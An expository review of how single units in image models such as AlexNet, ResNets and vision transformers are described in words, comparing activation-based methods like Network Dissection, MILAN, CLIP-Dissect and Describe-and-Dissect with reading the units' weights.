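# Explaining single neurons of vision models in words, from activations and weights

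## What a unit is, and what its activations and weights can show

An image model is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns information about it, usually a class label. Along the way, it computes many intermediate numbers, each produced by a small component called a neuron or unit. Neuron interpretation is the attempt to find out what single units do. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) reason that individual units might stand for variables that matter to later layers, because every layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

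Such a study can produce a phrase in ordinary language. For example, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, describe a unit in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, that responds most strongly to horizontal lines on the lower boundary of objects. When a model writes the phrase, that model is called the explainer.

To explain a unit, researchers can feed images to the network and record the unit's activations, the numbers it outputs. They can also inspect its weights, the numbers fixed by training, without using any images. Most published methods for image models use only activations.

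### The arithmetic of one unit

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, sums the products, adds a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The inputs $x_i$ are the activations of upstream units, those that feed into this one. The $w_i$ are its incoming weights, $b$ is a constant called the bias, and $a$ is the activation it passes to downstream units. An active upstream unit excites this one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

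Feucht and Bau work through a toy example with no bias. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, so the activation is 0.666, and nearly all of it comes from the third input. Each product is a contribution, which is a weight times the upstream activation on one particular input, so contributions change from image to image even though the weights are fixed. If the third upstream unit's activation had been zero, the largest weight would have contributed nothing. A list of a unit's largest weights therefore does not by itself explain why the unit fired on a given photograph.

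Another unit in the same toy layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is zero. A record of activations contains only that zero, so the strong inhibition behind it can be seen only in the weights or the contributions.

In a convolutional network the unit repeats this sum at every position of the image:

$$a(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \sum_d w_{c,d}\, x_c(p+d) + b\Big)$$

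Here $p$ is a position, $c$ runs over the upstream channels, and $d$ runs over the offsets inside a small window, say 3 × 3. The block of weights $w_{c,d}$ is the filter, or kernel. The same filter applies at every position, so the output is a grid of numbers called the activation map. A filter and its map together form one channel. The receptive field of a position in the map is the patch of the original picture that can affect the number there.

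Feucht and Bau note that some researchers reserve the word "neuron" for one position in a channel's map, while the papers they discuss mostly use it for the whole channel. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 channels, each with a map of 13 × 13 positions, so it has 43,264 neurons if every position counts and 256 units if every channel does. Descriptions of units concern channels, so ranking images by how strongly they excite a unit requires reducing each map to one number, commonly its maximum or its mean. The top-ranked images, or the regions of them where the map is highest, are the unit's exemplars.

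### AlexNet, layer by layer

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet contest (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). It has 60 million parameters in eight layers of weights, five convolutional (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected.

The filters of conv1 act directly on the red, green and blue values of the pixels. There are 96 of them, each 11 × 11 pixels wide, and they move across the picture in steps of four pixels. After training they turned out to be striped patterns of various orientations and frequencies, along with coloured blobs. (The paper gives the input as 224 pixels wide, which does not divide evenly into such steps. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech use 227, which gives a map of 55 × 55.)

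Two operations come between conv1 and conv2, and again between conv2 and conv3. Response normalization divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activity of neighbouring channels at the same position, and max-pooling keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 block. The $x_i$ that enter conv2 are therefore the normalized and pooled activations of conv1, and anyone who computes contributions has to use these values. Conv3, conv4 and conv5 follow one another directly. A last pooling step reduces each of the 256 maps of conv5 to 6 × 6, and the first fully connected layer takes all 9,216 values as input. The fully connected layers have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units. Each of these units has one activation per image instead of a map, and each of the final 1,000 stands for one class.

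Krizhevsky and colleagues split the original network's filters evenly between two graphics processors, because a single processor of the time had too little memory. The split matters when studying the weights, because filters in conv2, conv4 and conv5 take input only from channels on their own processor. Filters in conv3 take input from every channel of conv2, and the fully connected layers also take input from both processors.

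Most people who work with AlexNet today use a version without the split. *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (Krizhevsky, 2014) merged the halves into a single tower with 64, 192, 384, 384 and 256 filters and unrestricted connections between layers. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet* follows this design except in conv4, where it has 256 filters instead of 384. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, also leaves out the split.

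| Layer | Units, original | Upstream channels per filter, original | Incoming weights per unit, original | Units, PyTorch version | Upstream channels per filter, PyTorch version | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 3 (colours) | 363 | 64 | 3 (colours) | 11 × 11 |
| conv2 | 256 | 48 of 96 | 1,200 | 192 | all 64 | 51 × 51 |
| conv3 | 384 | all 256 | 2,304 | 384 | all 192 | 99 × 99 |
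| conv4 | 384 | 192 of 384 | 1,728 | 256 | all 384 | 131 × 131 |
| conv5 | 256 | 192 of 384 | 1,728 | 256 | all 256 | 163 × 163 |

The weight counts and receptive fields follow from the filter sizes and steps. Even in this small network, a full account of how one conv5 unit computes its response would have to cover 1,728 weights, most of which presumably matter little.

The split also affects which descriptions of a unit could be correct. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that, on every training run, the conv1 filters on one processor were largely indifferent to colour while those on the other were largely specific to it. A conv2 unit on the colour-indifferent side has no incoming weights from the colour filters, so its wiring alone would be reason to doubt an explainer that called it a detector of red things. This argument doesn't apply to the PyTorch version, where every conv2 filter has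 weights for all 64 conv1 channels. The split is also less informative in AlexNet's later layers, where *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that the specialisation is subtle, more like dozens of small clusters than two groups, and hard to distinguish from noise.

A description of a unit applies only to one trained set of weights. "Unit 300 of conv4" exists in the original and in the 2014 design but not in PyTorch's network. Even when two versions both have a unit with the same number, the two units need not be alike, because the order of channels in a layer is arbitrary.

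### A neuron in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Each layer adds to these vectors, and the running sum at each patch is called the residual stream. A layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between patches, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or "feed-forward") block, which processes each patch separately. The neurons that researchers try to describe are the hidden units of the MLP block. ViT-Base, a common mid-sized version, uses vectors of 768 numbers and has 3,072 such neurons in each of its 12 layers.

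Write $r$ for the residual stream at one patch and $\tilde r$ for the same vector after a rescaling step. Neuron $i$ computes

$$a_i = \phi(u_i \cdot \tilde r + b_i)$$

and the block adds $a_i v_i$ to the stream. The vector $u_i$ holds the incoming weights and $v_i$ the outgoing weights, each with 768 entries in ViT-Base. The function $\phi$ is usually GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that lets slightly negative values through. Apart from that, this is the unit equation over again, and the neuron even has something like an activation map, with one number per patch.

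Two differences do affect explanations. In AlexNet, each incoming weight of a conv4 unit belongs to a particular conv3 unit. In a transformer, each entry of $u_i$ belongs to a coordinate of the residual stream, where the outputs of all earlier blocks are summed, so an entry doesn't correspond to any particular upstream unit. The product $u_i \cdot v_j$ describes how an earlier neuron $j$ acts directly on neuron $i$, but it ignores the rescaling step and anything attention does in between. Voss and colleagues, writing about residual convolutional networks, which have the same additive design, expected the shared sum to be unusually hard to interpret and advised focusing on the units inside the blocks.

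An exemplar cropped around the patch where a transformer neuron is most active may leave out what activated it, because after a single attention block a patch vector can carry information from anywhere in the image. A conv2 unit in AlexNet, by contrast, cannot respond to anything outside its 51 × 51 pixels.

### CLIP and its joint embedding space

Many methods for describing units rely on CLIP, an OpenAI model made of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a vector of the same length. Training on captioned pictures pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, which produces a joint embedding space. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) explains that one can measure how similar a text is to an image in this space. A method can then choose, from a long list of phrases, the one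 closest to a unit's exemplars. The phrase describes those images as CLIP represents them. The unit itself has no vector in the joint space, which contains only the final outputs of CLIP's two networks. Researchers also study CLIP itself, whose image network may be convolutional or a vision transformer. Feucht and Bau discuss a unit in one convolutional version that researchers named for Spider-Man. They stress that a model trained to match captions has to extract high-level meaning from pictures, so what holds for CLIP's units need not hold for AlexNet's.

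### Three claims that a description can make

"This unit detects cars" can mean that the unit responds to cars, that it computes its response from the parts of cars, or that the rest of the network uses its output to recognize cars. One of these claims can be true without the others. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car detector in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier. Its incoming weights favour car windows in the upper part of the filter and wheels in the lower part, so it does compute its response from the parts of cars. But the next layer has no dedicated car unit. The network instead spreads the car signal over a number of units that seem to be mainly dog detectors, a fact that the unit's responses to photographs of cars could not show.

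Exemplars, the images that activate a unit most strongly, are imperfect evidence of what the unit responds to. If they all show ski slopes, then "snow", "skiers" and "large white areas" fit equally well as explanations. They also give little evidence of what activates the unit only moderately.

A unit's incoming weights show how it computes its response, but a weight can be interpreted only if we know what the input it multiplies represents. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) treats understanding the neurons as the first step and understanding the weights between them as the second, and describes neither as easy. In AlexNet, only conv1 has inputs whose meaning is known in advance, because they are pixel colours. In every later layer, an explanation based on incoming weights relies on descriptions of upstream units, so mistakes in those descriptions carry over into the explanation.

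Outgoing weights provide evidence about what the unit's output does, but interpreting them requires knowing what the downstream units represent, and only the last layer feeds something with a fixed meaning, the class labels. Outgoing weights also show only the unit's direct effect on downstream units. Whether that effect changes the network's answer depends on everything else those units receive. Ablation is a more direct test, in which the experimenter sets the unit's output to zero, or to its mean, and measures what changes. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier in which removing one "snow" unit lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 percent. Ablation provides evidence about the third claim but not the first. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish experiments that alter the input and measure the neuron from experiments that alter the neuron and measure the output.

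A unit is easier to explain if it has one meaning, but some units are polysemantic, which means they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle property that the three share. Polysemanticity complicates the reading of weights even more than the reading of exemplars, because a single weight between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations. Researchers disagree about whether the single unit is the right thing to describe, and the main alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a feature, made up of a weighted combination of units. A feature has exemplars just as a unit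 does, but its weights belong to the autoencoder and not to the image model, so explaining how the image model computes it requires going back through the units.

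## Descriptions drawn from the images that excite a unit

Before 2017, researchers named a unit by looking through its exemplars and writing down what those images had in common. The methods below automate this process, generating descriptions from images and recorded activations without using the unit's weights. They differ mainly in how much of each image the explainer receives and where the words come from.

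### Network Dissection: overlap with labelled masks

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each unit as a crude tool for outlining things in pictures and looked for the thing it outlined best. For this they needed pictures in which people had already marked what is where. Their collection, called Broden, merges five labelled image sets and covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. (The paper puts the number of concepts at 1,197 in one place, while its table of categories adds up to 1,376.)

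The procedure for a unit $k$ has four steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the level $T_k$ that only 0.5 percent of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture and mark the pixels where it reaches $T_k$. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for each image $x$.
4. Compare these masks with the human-labelled masks $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$, using the intersection over union:

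$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. The unit counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and it takes the name of the best-scoring concept.

The cut-off of 0.04 is low partly because the unit's masks from step 2 cover only about 0.5 percent of all pixels. If a concept covers 10 percent of all pixels, even a unit that never fired outside it would score only about 0.05, and a concept that covers much more than an eighth of the pixels could hardly pass. The measure therefore favours concepts that cover little of the picture. Even the ResNet units that Bau and colleagues show on the project's web page as example detectors of things like houses, dogs and trains score only between 0.087 and 0.293.

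To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers 15 images for each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, with the active regions highlighted. They counted only units for which the workers accepted an earlier description written by a person, which left 194 of the 256 units in conv5 and 57 of the 96 in conv1. In conv5 the workers accepted the automatic label for 71 percent of these units, against 91 percent for human labels in a second round. In conv1 the figures were 37 and 82 percent. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to Broden having too few words for simple colours and textures. A method of this kind can't find a concept that nobody labelled, and it can also choose a similar but wrong one, as with a conv4 unit that a person had labelled "horizontal lines" and the algorithm labelled "crosswalk".

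In the same paper, Bau and colleagues used the method to test whether it makes sense to name single units. They replaced the 256 channels of conv5 with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that loses no information and doesn't change the accuracy the network can reach. The number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80 percent. In this layer, the network's own units match Broden's concepts far better than arbitrary directions do.

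### MILAN: a captioner trained on human descriptions

MILAN, a method by Hernandez and colleagues, generates a phrase for each unit instead of using a fixed list. It starts from the 15 images that excite the unit most, each with a mask marking the region where the activation exceeds the unit's 99th percentile.

MILAN needed captions for what several image regions share, but ordinary captioning data describe one picture at a time. The team therefore showed each unit's exemplars to three people, collecting 60,000 descriptions for about 20,000 units from seven networks. Two of the networks are AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other on scenes. The team then trained a captioning model on these descriptions. The model passes the exemplars through a separate ImageNet classifier, a ResNet101, rather than the unit's own network. It uses the masks to pool the classifier's features, so that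 each exemplar becomes one vector dominated by the highlighted region. A text decoder then writes a phrase of up to 15 words from the 15 vectors.

Left to itself, such a captioner tends towards safe, vague phrases, because these are likely for almost any set of pictures. MILAN corrects for this with the score

$$\mathrm{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability the captioner assigns to description $d$ given the exemplars $E$. The term $p(d)$ comes from a language model trained on the same human descriptions but without the images, so it measures how common a description is across all units. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for common descriptions.

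Suppose there are two candidates, "animals" and "dog noses", and the probabilities are as follows (the numbers are invented). People often write "animals", so $p(d)$ is 0.05, and they seldom write "dog noses", so $p(d)$ is 0.001. The captioner gives "animals" a probability of 0.10. For "dog noses" take two cases: a unit whose exemplars nearly all show noses, where the captioner gives 0.06, and a unit with mixed animal pictures, where it gives 0.01. With natural logarithms the scores come out like this:

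| Candidate | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" (either unit) | −2.30 | −1.70 | 0.69 |
| "dog noses", for the unit with mostly noses | −2.81 | −1.43 | 4.09 |
| "dog noses", for the unit with mixed animals | −4.61 | −3.22 | 2.30 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the vague phrase wins for both units. At 0.2, "dog noses" wins only for the first unit, whose exemplars support it. At 1, it wins for both, which is a mistake for the second unit because the phrase fits the pictures poorly and wins because it is rare. "Dog noses" overtakes the vague phrase at about 0.13 for the first unit and 0.59 for the second. Hernandez and colleagues use 0.2, and they re-rank only 50 phrases that the captioner already finds likely. Another reason they give for a small $\lambda$ is that the full penalty also falls on words like "the" and produces broken English.

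They tested MILAN by leaving one network out of the training data and comparing MILAN's descriptions of that network's units with those written by people. They measured the similarity with BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's word vectors.

| Held-out network | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
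| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, scenes | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Compositional Explanations, a 2020 method that joins Broden-style labels with "and", "or" and "not", scored 0.03 or less throughout. MILAN scored 0.34 on the MLP neurons of a vision transformer after training only on convolutional networks, about the same as its 0.35 on AlexNet units after training on ResNet units.

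A score of 0.38 is hard to judge. The human annotators agreed with one another at only 0.25 on the ImageNet AlexNet and 0.17 on the scene ResNet. A model trained on thousands of these captions can learn the typical wording and so match the average annotator better than annotators match each other, without being more correct. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) took 103 ResNet152 units whose annotators roughly agreed and labelled every one "depictions". By all three text-similarity measures they tried, this useless label was closer to the human annotations, on average, than the descriptions from MILAN or the two other methods compared. So matching the annotations is weak evidence that a description is right, at least for ResNet152.

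Hernandez and colleagues also report some informative mistakes by MILAN. A person described what excites one conv5 unit in AlexNet as yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects, while MILAN described it as "noodle dishes". For a transformer neuron whose highlighted regions show the crowd at sporting events, MILAN produced "athletes", which describes what surrounds those regions. MILAN's descriptions are also shorter than people's, averaging 2.7 words against 4.5.

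Better evidence comes from what the team did with the descriptions. In one experiment they trained a small ResNet on ten classes, with the correct class name printed in the corner of half the training pictures, and then tested it on pictures that carried random class names. Its accuracy was 58.8 percent, compared with 69.9 percent on pictures without the misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The team deleted these text units one at a time, beginning with those whose removal did the least harm on ordinary pictures, and after 13 deletions accuracy on the misleading pictures had risen by 4.9 points. Deleting units by the same rule but without regard to their descriptions gained less than one point, so the descriptions did pick out units with the predicted effect. (They used the misleading pictures to decide when to stop; a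 stopping rule that didn't use them gained 3.1 points.)

Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN in a privacy audit to check whether networks still form face units when trained on versions of ImageNet that blur every human face. They searched MILAN's descriptions for words such as "face" and "eyes", then inspected the matching units by hand to decide which were selective for human faces. They found 142 such units in 12 networks trained on blurred pictures, compared with 213 in the same architectures trained on ordinary ImageNet. A few of the 142 seemed to prefer women's faces or Asian faces.

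### Matching exemplars to phrases with CLIP

Collecting 60,000 captions is expensive, and a captioner trained on them may do badly on unfamiliar images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to match words to units, which requires no labelled images or training. The user supplies a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, and the unit's response to each image is measured as the mean of its activation map. The unit's label is the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's responses.

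"Best follows" turned out to need care. Plain cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers did badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly excite the unit. Oikarinen and Weng settled on a relative of MILAN's score:

$$\mathrm{score}(t) = \sum_x \log\big(1 + q_x\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

CLIP assigns word $t$ the probability $p(t \mid x)$ for image $x$, out of all the words on the list. The weight $q_x$ is the confidence that the image belongs among the unit's exemplars. It falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. Because $q_x$ is always below 1, an exemplar that doesn't fit the word at all lowers the score by a limited amount, so one odd image can't rule the word out. The other term, with $\lambda = 1$, serves the same purpose as in MILAN, but here $p(t)$ is the word's average fit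 to the exemplars of the units in the same layer, so a word that suits every unit in the layer scores lower.

No one knows the correct description of a hidden unit, so Oikarinen and Weng ran their main test on the last layer, where each unit stands for a class and the correct description is the class name. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the similarity between description and class name, measured with the sentence-comparison model mpnet, was 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. When CLIP-Dissect chose from a list of the 1,000 class names, it picked exactly the right one for 95 percent of units. The last layer is an easy case because training forces its units to match nameable categories. There is less evidence for hidden units. In a check of 500 random ones, the description was a good match for 65.5 percent on average.

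CLIP-Dissect can also name things that none of the probe images show. With CIFAR-100 as the probe set, which contains no dogs or birds, it gave the correct breed to 46 of 118 dog units in the last layer and the correct species to 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably those pictures are closer to "heron" in CLIP's space than the other probe images are, and also excite the heron units more. Someone who checked the label "heron" against these exemplars would have wrongly rejected it, and a hidden unit has no class name that would reveal the mistake.

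Oikarinen and Weng looked at weights only after they had the labels. In the last layer of the ResNet-50, they found that units connected by larger weights tended to have more similar labels. The correlation was 0.12 over all two million weights and 0.26 over the largest 50,000.

The method loses precision because CLIP is given whole images, without information about where in the image the unit was active. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, also use CLIP but add the location, which they find by occlusion. They take a unit's top images, make many copies of each, and cover a different small region in each copy. The larger the change in the unit's activation, the more the covered region matters. They then average the covered regions, weighted by these changes, to make a mask that keeps the important part of the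 image.

For each class in the dataset, GPT-3 lists short phrases about features that distinguish the class in an image. CLIP compares every phrase with the masked exemplars, and the phrase with the highest average similarity becomes the description. Unlike MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, the method doesn't lower the scores of phrases that fit every unit.

The study by Zhao and colleagues is one of the few to cover both AlexNet and a vision transformer. It describes an AlexNet conv3 unit as "squares", a conv5 unit as "beak", and a transformer neuron as "a clock face with numbers or markings". Five people described the same exemplars, and Zhao and colleagues report a high level of agreement, but they support this with selected examples and give no score. Their quantitative results come from ablation. Removing one unit, described as "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado", lowered accuracy on the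 class "guacamole" by 84 percent. This shows that the unit matters for classifying guacamole, but it is weaker evidence for the wording, because GPT-3 wrote the phrases from the class names, and any unit that is active on pictures of guacamole is likely to receive one of guacamole's phrases.

### Describe-and-Dissect: candidates tested on synthetic images

Bai and colleagues' pipeline, Describe-and-Dissect, produces free-text descriptions using three existing models instead of a captioner of their own. It first crops the most active regions from a unit's top images and adds these crops to the probe set. It then selects the images with the highest mean activation from the combined set of whole images and crops, and an image captioner (BLIP) describes each one separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo generates five short phrases for what most of the captions have in common.

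An image generator, Stable Diffusion, then makes ten pictures for each phrase. The network under study processes all 50, and the pipeline ranks them by how strongly they excite the unit. If the unit really responds to what a phrase names, pictures made from that phrase should rank high. The candidates are ordered by their five best pictures, and the best of the five receives a factor of 4, the next 3, and so on down to 0. The pipeline multiplies this factor by the similarity, according to CLIP, between the candidate's pictures and the original exemplars, and the candidate with the highest product becomes the description. None of the earlier methods feeds the unit new pictures made to test a description. (Later systems go further and let an agent design its own experiments.)

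Crowd workers compared the resulting descriptions with those from three earlier methods, for units in hidden layers of a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18. They saw the ten images that most excited a unit and rated each description from 1 to 5.

| | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, ResNet-50 | 3.14 | 3.21 | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| Chosen as best, ResNet-50 | 12.7% | 13.3% | 23.1% | 50.9% |
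| Mean rating, ResNet-18 | 3.33 | 3.14 | 3.52 | 4.14 |
| Chosen as best, ResNet-18 | 12.6% | 13.3% | 19.4% | 54.7% |

Describe-and-Dissect's lead is large, but the set-up helped it somewhat. The raters saw the images with the highest mean activation, which is how CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect choose exemplars. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by the highest single activation would probably have been better for MILAN. On the last layer of the ResNet-50, they compared their method only with MILAN, and it scored 0.46 on the mpnet measure to MILAN's 0.28. They left out CLIP-Dissect because its word list can contain the class names. CLIP-Dissect's published score on the same network with common English words is higher, at 0.53.

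The synthetic pictures improved the ratings only slightly. In a separate test, descriptions from the full pipeline received an average rating of 3.97, compared with 3.84 for GPT's first suggestion, and the two were equal in the earliest block. These ratings may well miss the benefit, though, because the synthetic pictures are meant to expose phrases that fit the exemplars by coincidence, and raters who see only the exemplars can't tell such phrases from correct ones.

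The pipeline is slow, taking about 39 seconds per unit, and it gets information about the exemplars only from captions. Bai and colleagues expect it to miss purely visual properties such as contrast, and they show a unit for animal ears whose description doesn't mention ears.

### The choices behind a set of exemplars

| Method | What the explainer sees | Exemplars per unit | Words | Probe images | Main tests |
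|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Masks only | All regions above the top 0.5% level | Broden's labels | Broden, labelled by pixel | AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG, ResNet |
| MILAN | Images with masks | 15 | Free text, in the annotators' style | Any images | AlexNet, ResNet, an image generator, a vision transformer |
| CLIP-Dissect | Whole images | 100, almost equally weighted | 20,000 common words, or any list | Any images | ResNet |
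| Zhao and colleagues | Images masked by occlusion | A fixed number of top images | GPT-3 phrases for each class | ImageNet, scenes | AlexNet, ResNet, a vision transformer |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Crops and whole images | A fixed number of top images and crops | Free text | ImageNet and Broden | ResNet |

CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect have also produced sample descriptions for vision transformers, but neither study includes AlexNet. The measured results for AlexNet therefore come from Network Dissection, MILAN, and the ablation figures of Zhao and colleagues.

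How much of each image to show the explainer depends on the size of the unit's receptive field. Showing the whole image can lead the explainer to describe the scene. A conv1 unit in AlexNet receives so few pixels that a label such as "harbour" can only describe the surroundings of whatever activated it. Bai and colleagues discuss a unit in the first block of ResNet-50 whose crops suggested "blue" while the whole images suggested "aquatic", and they consider "aquatic" the better label. That seems doubtful, since a unit at that depth receives a window only about 35 pixels across, and "blue" may be all it responds to. In later layers, a tight crop can cut away what makes the region recognizable.

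In transformers, occlusion can find the region that activated a neuron even when attention has carried the information to another patch, an advantage the study doesn't mention. However, it requires thousands of runs of the network for every exemplar if the covered region moves in steps of three pixels, as in Zhao and colleagues' method.

The exemplars also depend on whether a method ranks images by the maximum or the mean of the activation map. For example, a conv5 unit in AlexNet has 169 positions in its map. If one image produces an activation of 100 at a single position and zero elsewhere, and another produces 2 everywhere, the first ranks higher by the maximum (100 against 2) and the second by the mean (2 against 0.59). Ranking by the maximum favors small objects, while ranking by the mean favors textures and things that fill the frame, so two methods may accurately describe different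 exemplars of the same unit. Bai and colleagues remark that papers make this choice with little or no justification.

The number of exemplars matters most for units with more than one meaning. If a unit responds most strongly to cat faces and a little less to car fronts, its top 15 images may show only cats, while its top 100 may include both, so that no single phrase fits. Describe-and-Dissect tends to give such a unit a vague description such as "patterned items".

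A fixed vocabulary makes methods easy to compare and prevents nonsensical descriptions, but it limits them to the concepts on the list. Free text allows descriptions such as MILAN's "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", but it can be vague and occasionally includes made-up details.

The probe images may matter more than any of this. Oikarinen and Weng gave CLIP-Dissect the class names to choose from and changed only the images. It named 95 percent of the last-layer units correctly with ImageNet images, 70.5 percent with Broden and 46 percent with CIFAR-100.

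### What exemplars leave out

Exemplars don't show inhibition, because an image that inhibits a ReLU unit gives an activation of zero and never ranks among the top 15 or 100. A unit that responds to round shapes unless there is fur around them would be described as "round shapes", with no mention of fur. Zhao and colleagues' occlusion can detect inhibition, because covering an inhibiting region raises the activation. But their measure uses the absolute change in activation, so the mask would include that region as though it excited the unit.

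Exemplars also do not show how a unit computes its response. Two units could have the same top 100 images but compute their responses differently, one by adding up evidence of windows and wheels and the other by matching the texture of shiny paint. All five methods would describe both units the same way, although the second would presumably fail to respond to a rusty car.

A similar problem arises within the description itself when another cue always accompanies the named one. Hernandez and colleagues introduce MILAN with a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass without animals. Exemplars can support the claim that the unit responds to grass near animals, but the claim that it doesn't respond to grass alone needs pictures of empty grass that leave the unit inactive, and MILAN's explainer never receives any. FALCON, a 2023 method that Bai and colleagues compare with theirs,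 collects pictures that resemble the exemplars but hardly excite the unit. The synthetic pictures in Describe-and-Dissect help in a similar way if the image generator doesn't put animals in its pictures of grass.

Top images are also a poor guide to whether a unit matters to the network, and there is evidence that the highest activations account for only a small part of a unit's effect. Bai and colleagues applied their method to a ResNet-50 that classifies satellite pictures. Almost 42 percent of the units in its last block received descriptions related to fishing, and removing all of these units did not change accuracy in any class. Another 30 percent had descriptions that mentioned pink or purple. Those descriptions seem no more relevant to land use, but removing the units cut accuracy from 95 to 24 percent.

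## What the weights of an image model reveal about a unit

AlexNet's weights are easiest to read in its first layer, where Network Dissection's labels did poorly, and reading them requires no photographs.

### AlexNet's first layer, and the trouble with the second

A conv1 filter has one weight for each of three colours at each of 11 × 11 pixels, which is the format of a small colour picture. Weights can be negative and brightness can't, so the display uses mid-grey for zero. The picture shows the pattern that excites the unit most. For a patch of pixels $x$ the unit computes $w \cdot x + b$, and

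$$w \cdot x \le \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert$$

with equality only when $x$ is a positive multiple of $w$. Among all patches of equal overall contrast, the one that looks like the filter therefore gives the highest activation. (AlexNet subtracts average pixel values from the input, so $x$ has negative entries as well.)

A conv1 unit multiplies each pixel in a patch by its weight, adds the results and the bias, and passes the sum through a ReLU. For example, a toy filter over four pixels in a row might have weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and no bias. A patch with the same values as the weights gives 4, and an even patch of 1, 1, 1, 1 gives 0. A patch with light and dark swapped gives −4, which the ReLU turns into 0. Since the response to any other patch can be calculated the same way, the weights and bias describe the unit completely, and explaining it only requires putting a picture of the weights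 into words.

In the PyTorch version, a conv2 filter covers 5 × 5 positions and has weights for 64 upstream channels, too many for a single colour picture, which has only three. One could print the filter as 64 small grey grids instead. A bright spot in grid 17 would mean that conv1's channel 17 excites the unit when it is active at that offset, and the reader could look at the picture of channel 17 to see what it responds to. This doesn't work for a conv3 unit, because its upstream units are conv2 units, which have no such pictures and need names from another source.

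Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, note that researchers often show first-layer filters but rarely look at the weights of later layers. They describe a quick way to view these weights by compressing a filter's many input channels into three, shown as red, green and blue. The compression uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which finds a few patterns that add up to roughly the original weights. The pictures show whether the filter has an orderly spatial layout, but the colours don't correspond to anything nameable.

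An orderly layout of weights may also have little to do with what the unit detects. In the last layers of InceptionV1, nearly all filters look like horizontal bands. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a summary of articles from the journal of that name, reports that Petrov and colleagues (2021) found the same banding in the final convolutional layer of ResNet50 and VGG19 but not in AlexNet, which lacks the global average pooling that reduces each final map to one number.

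### Reading InceptionV1 by hand

*Visualizing Weights* and *Zoom In* belong to Circuits, a series in the online journal Distill whose authors tried to explain InceptionV1 unit by unit. To name a unit's inputs, they relied mainly on feature visualization, which adjusts the pixels of an image until the unit being visualized responds strongly. *Visualizing Weights* compares these images to the variable names a programmer assigns when reverse-engineering a compiled program. Feature visualization needs no photographs, but it does require running the network, so even this way of interpreting a hidden unit doesn't rely on its weights alone.

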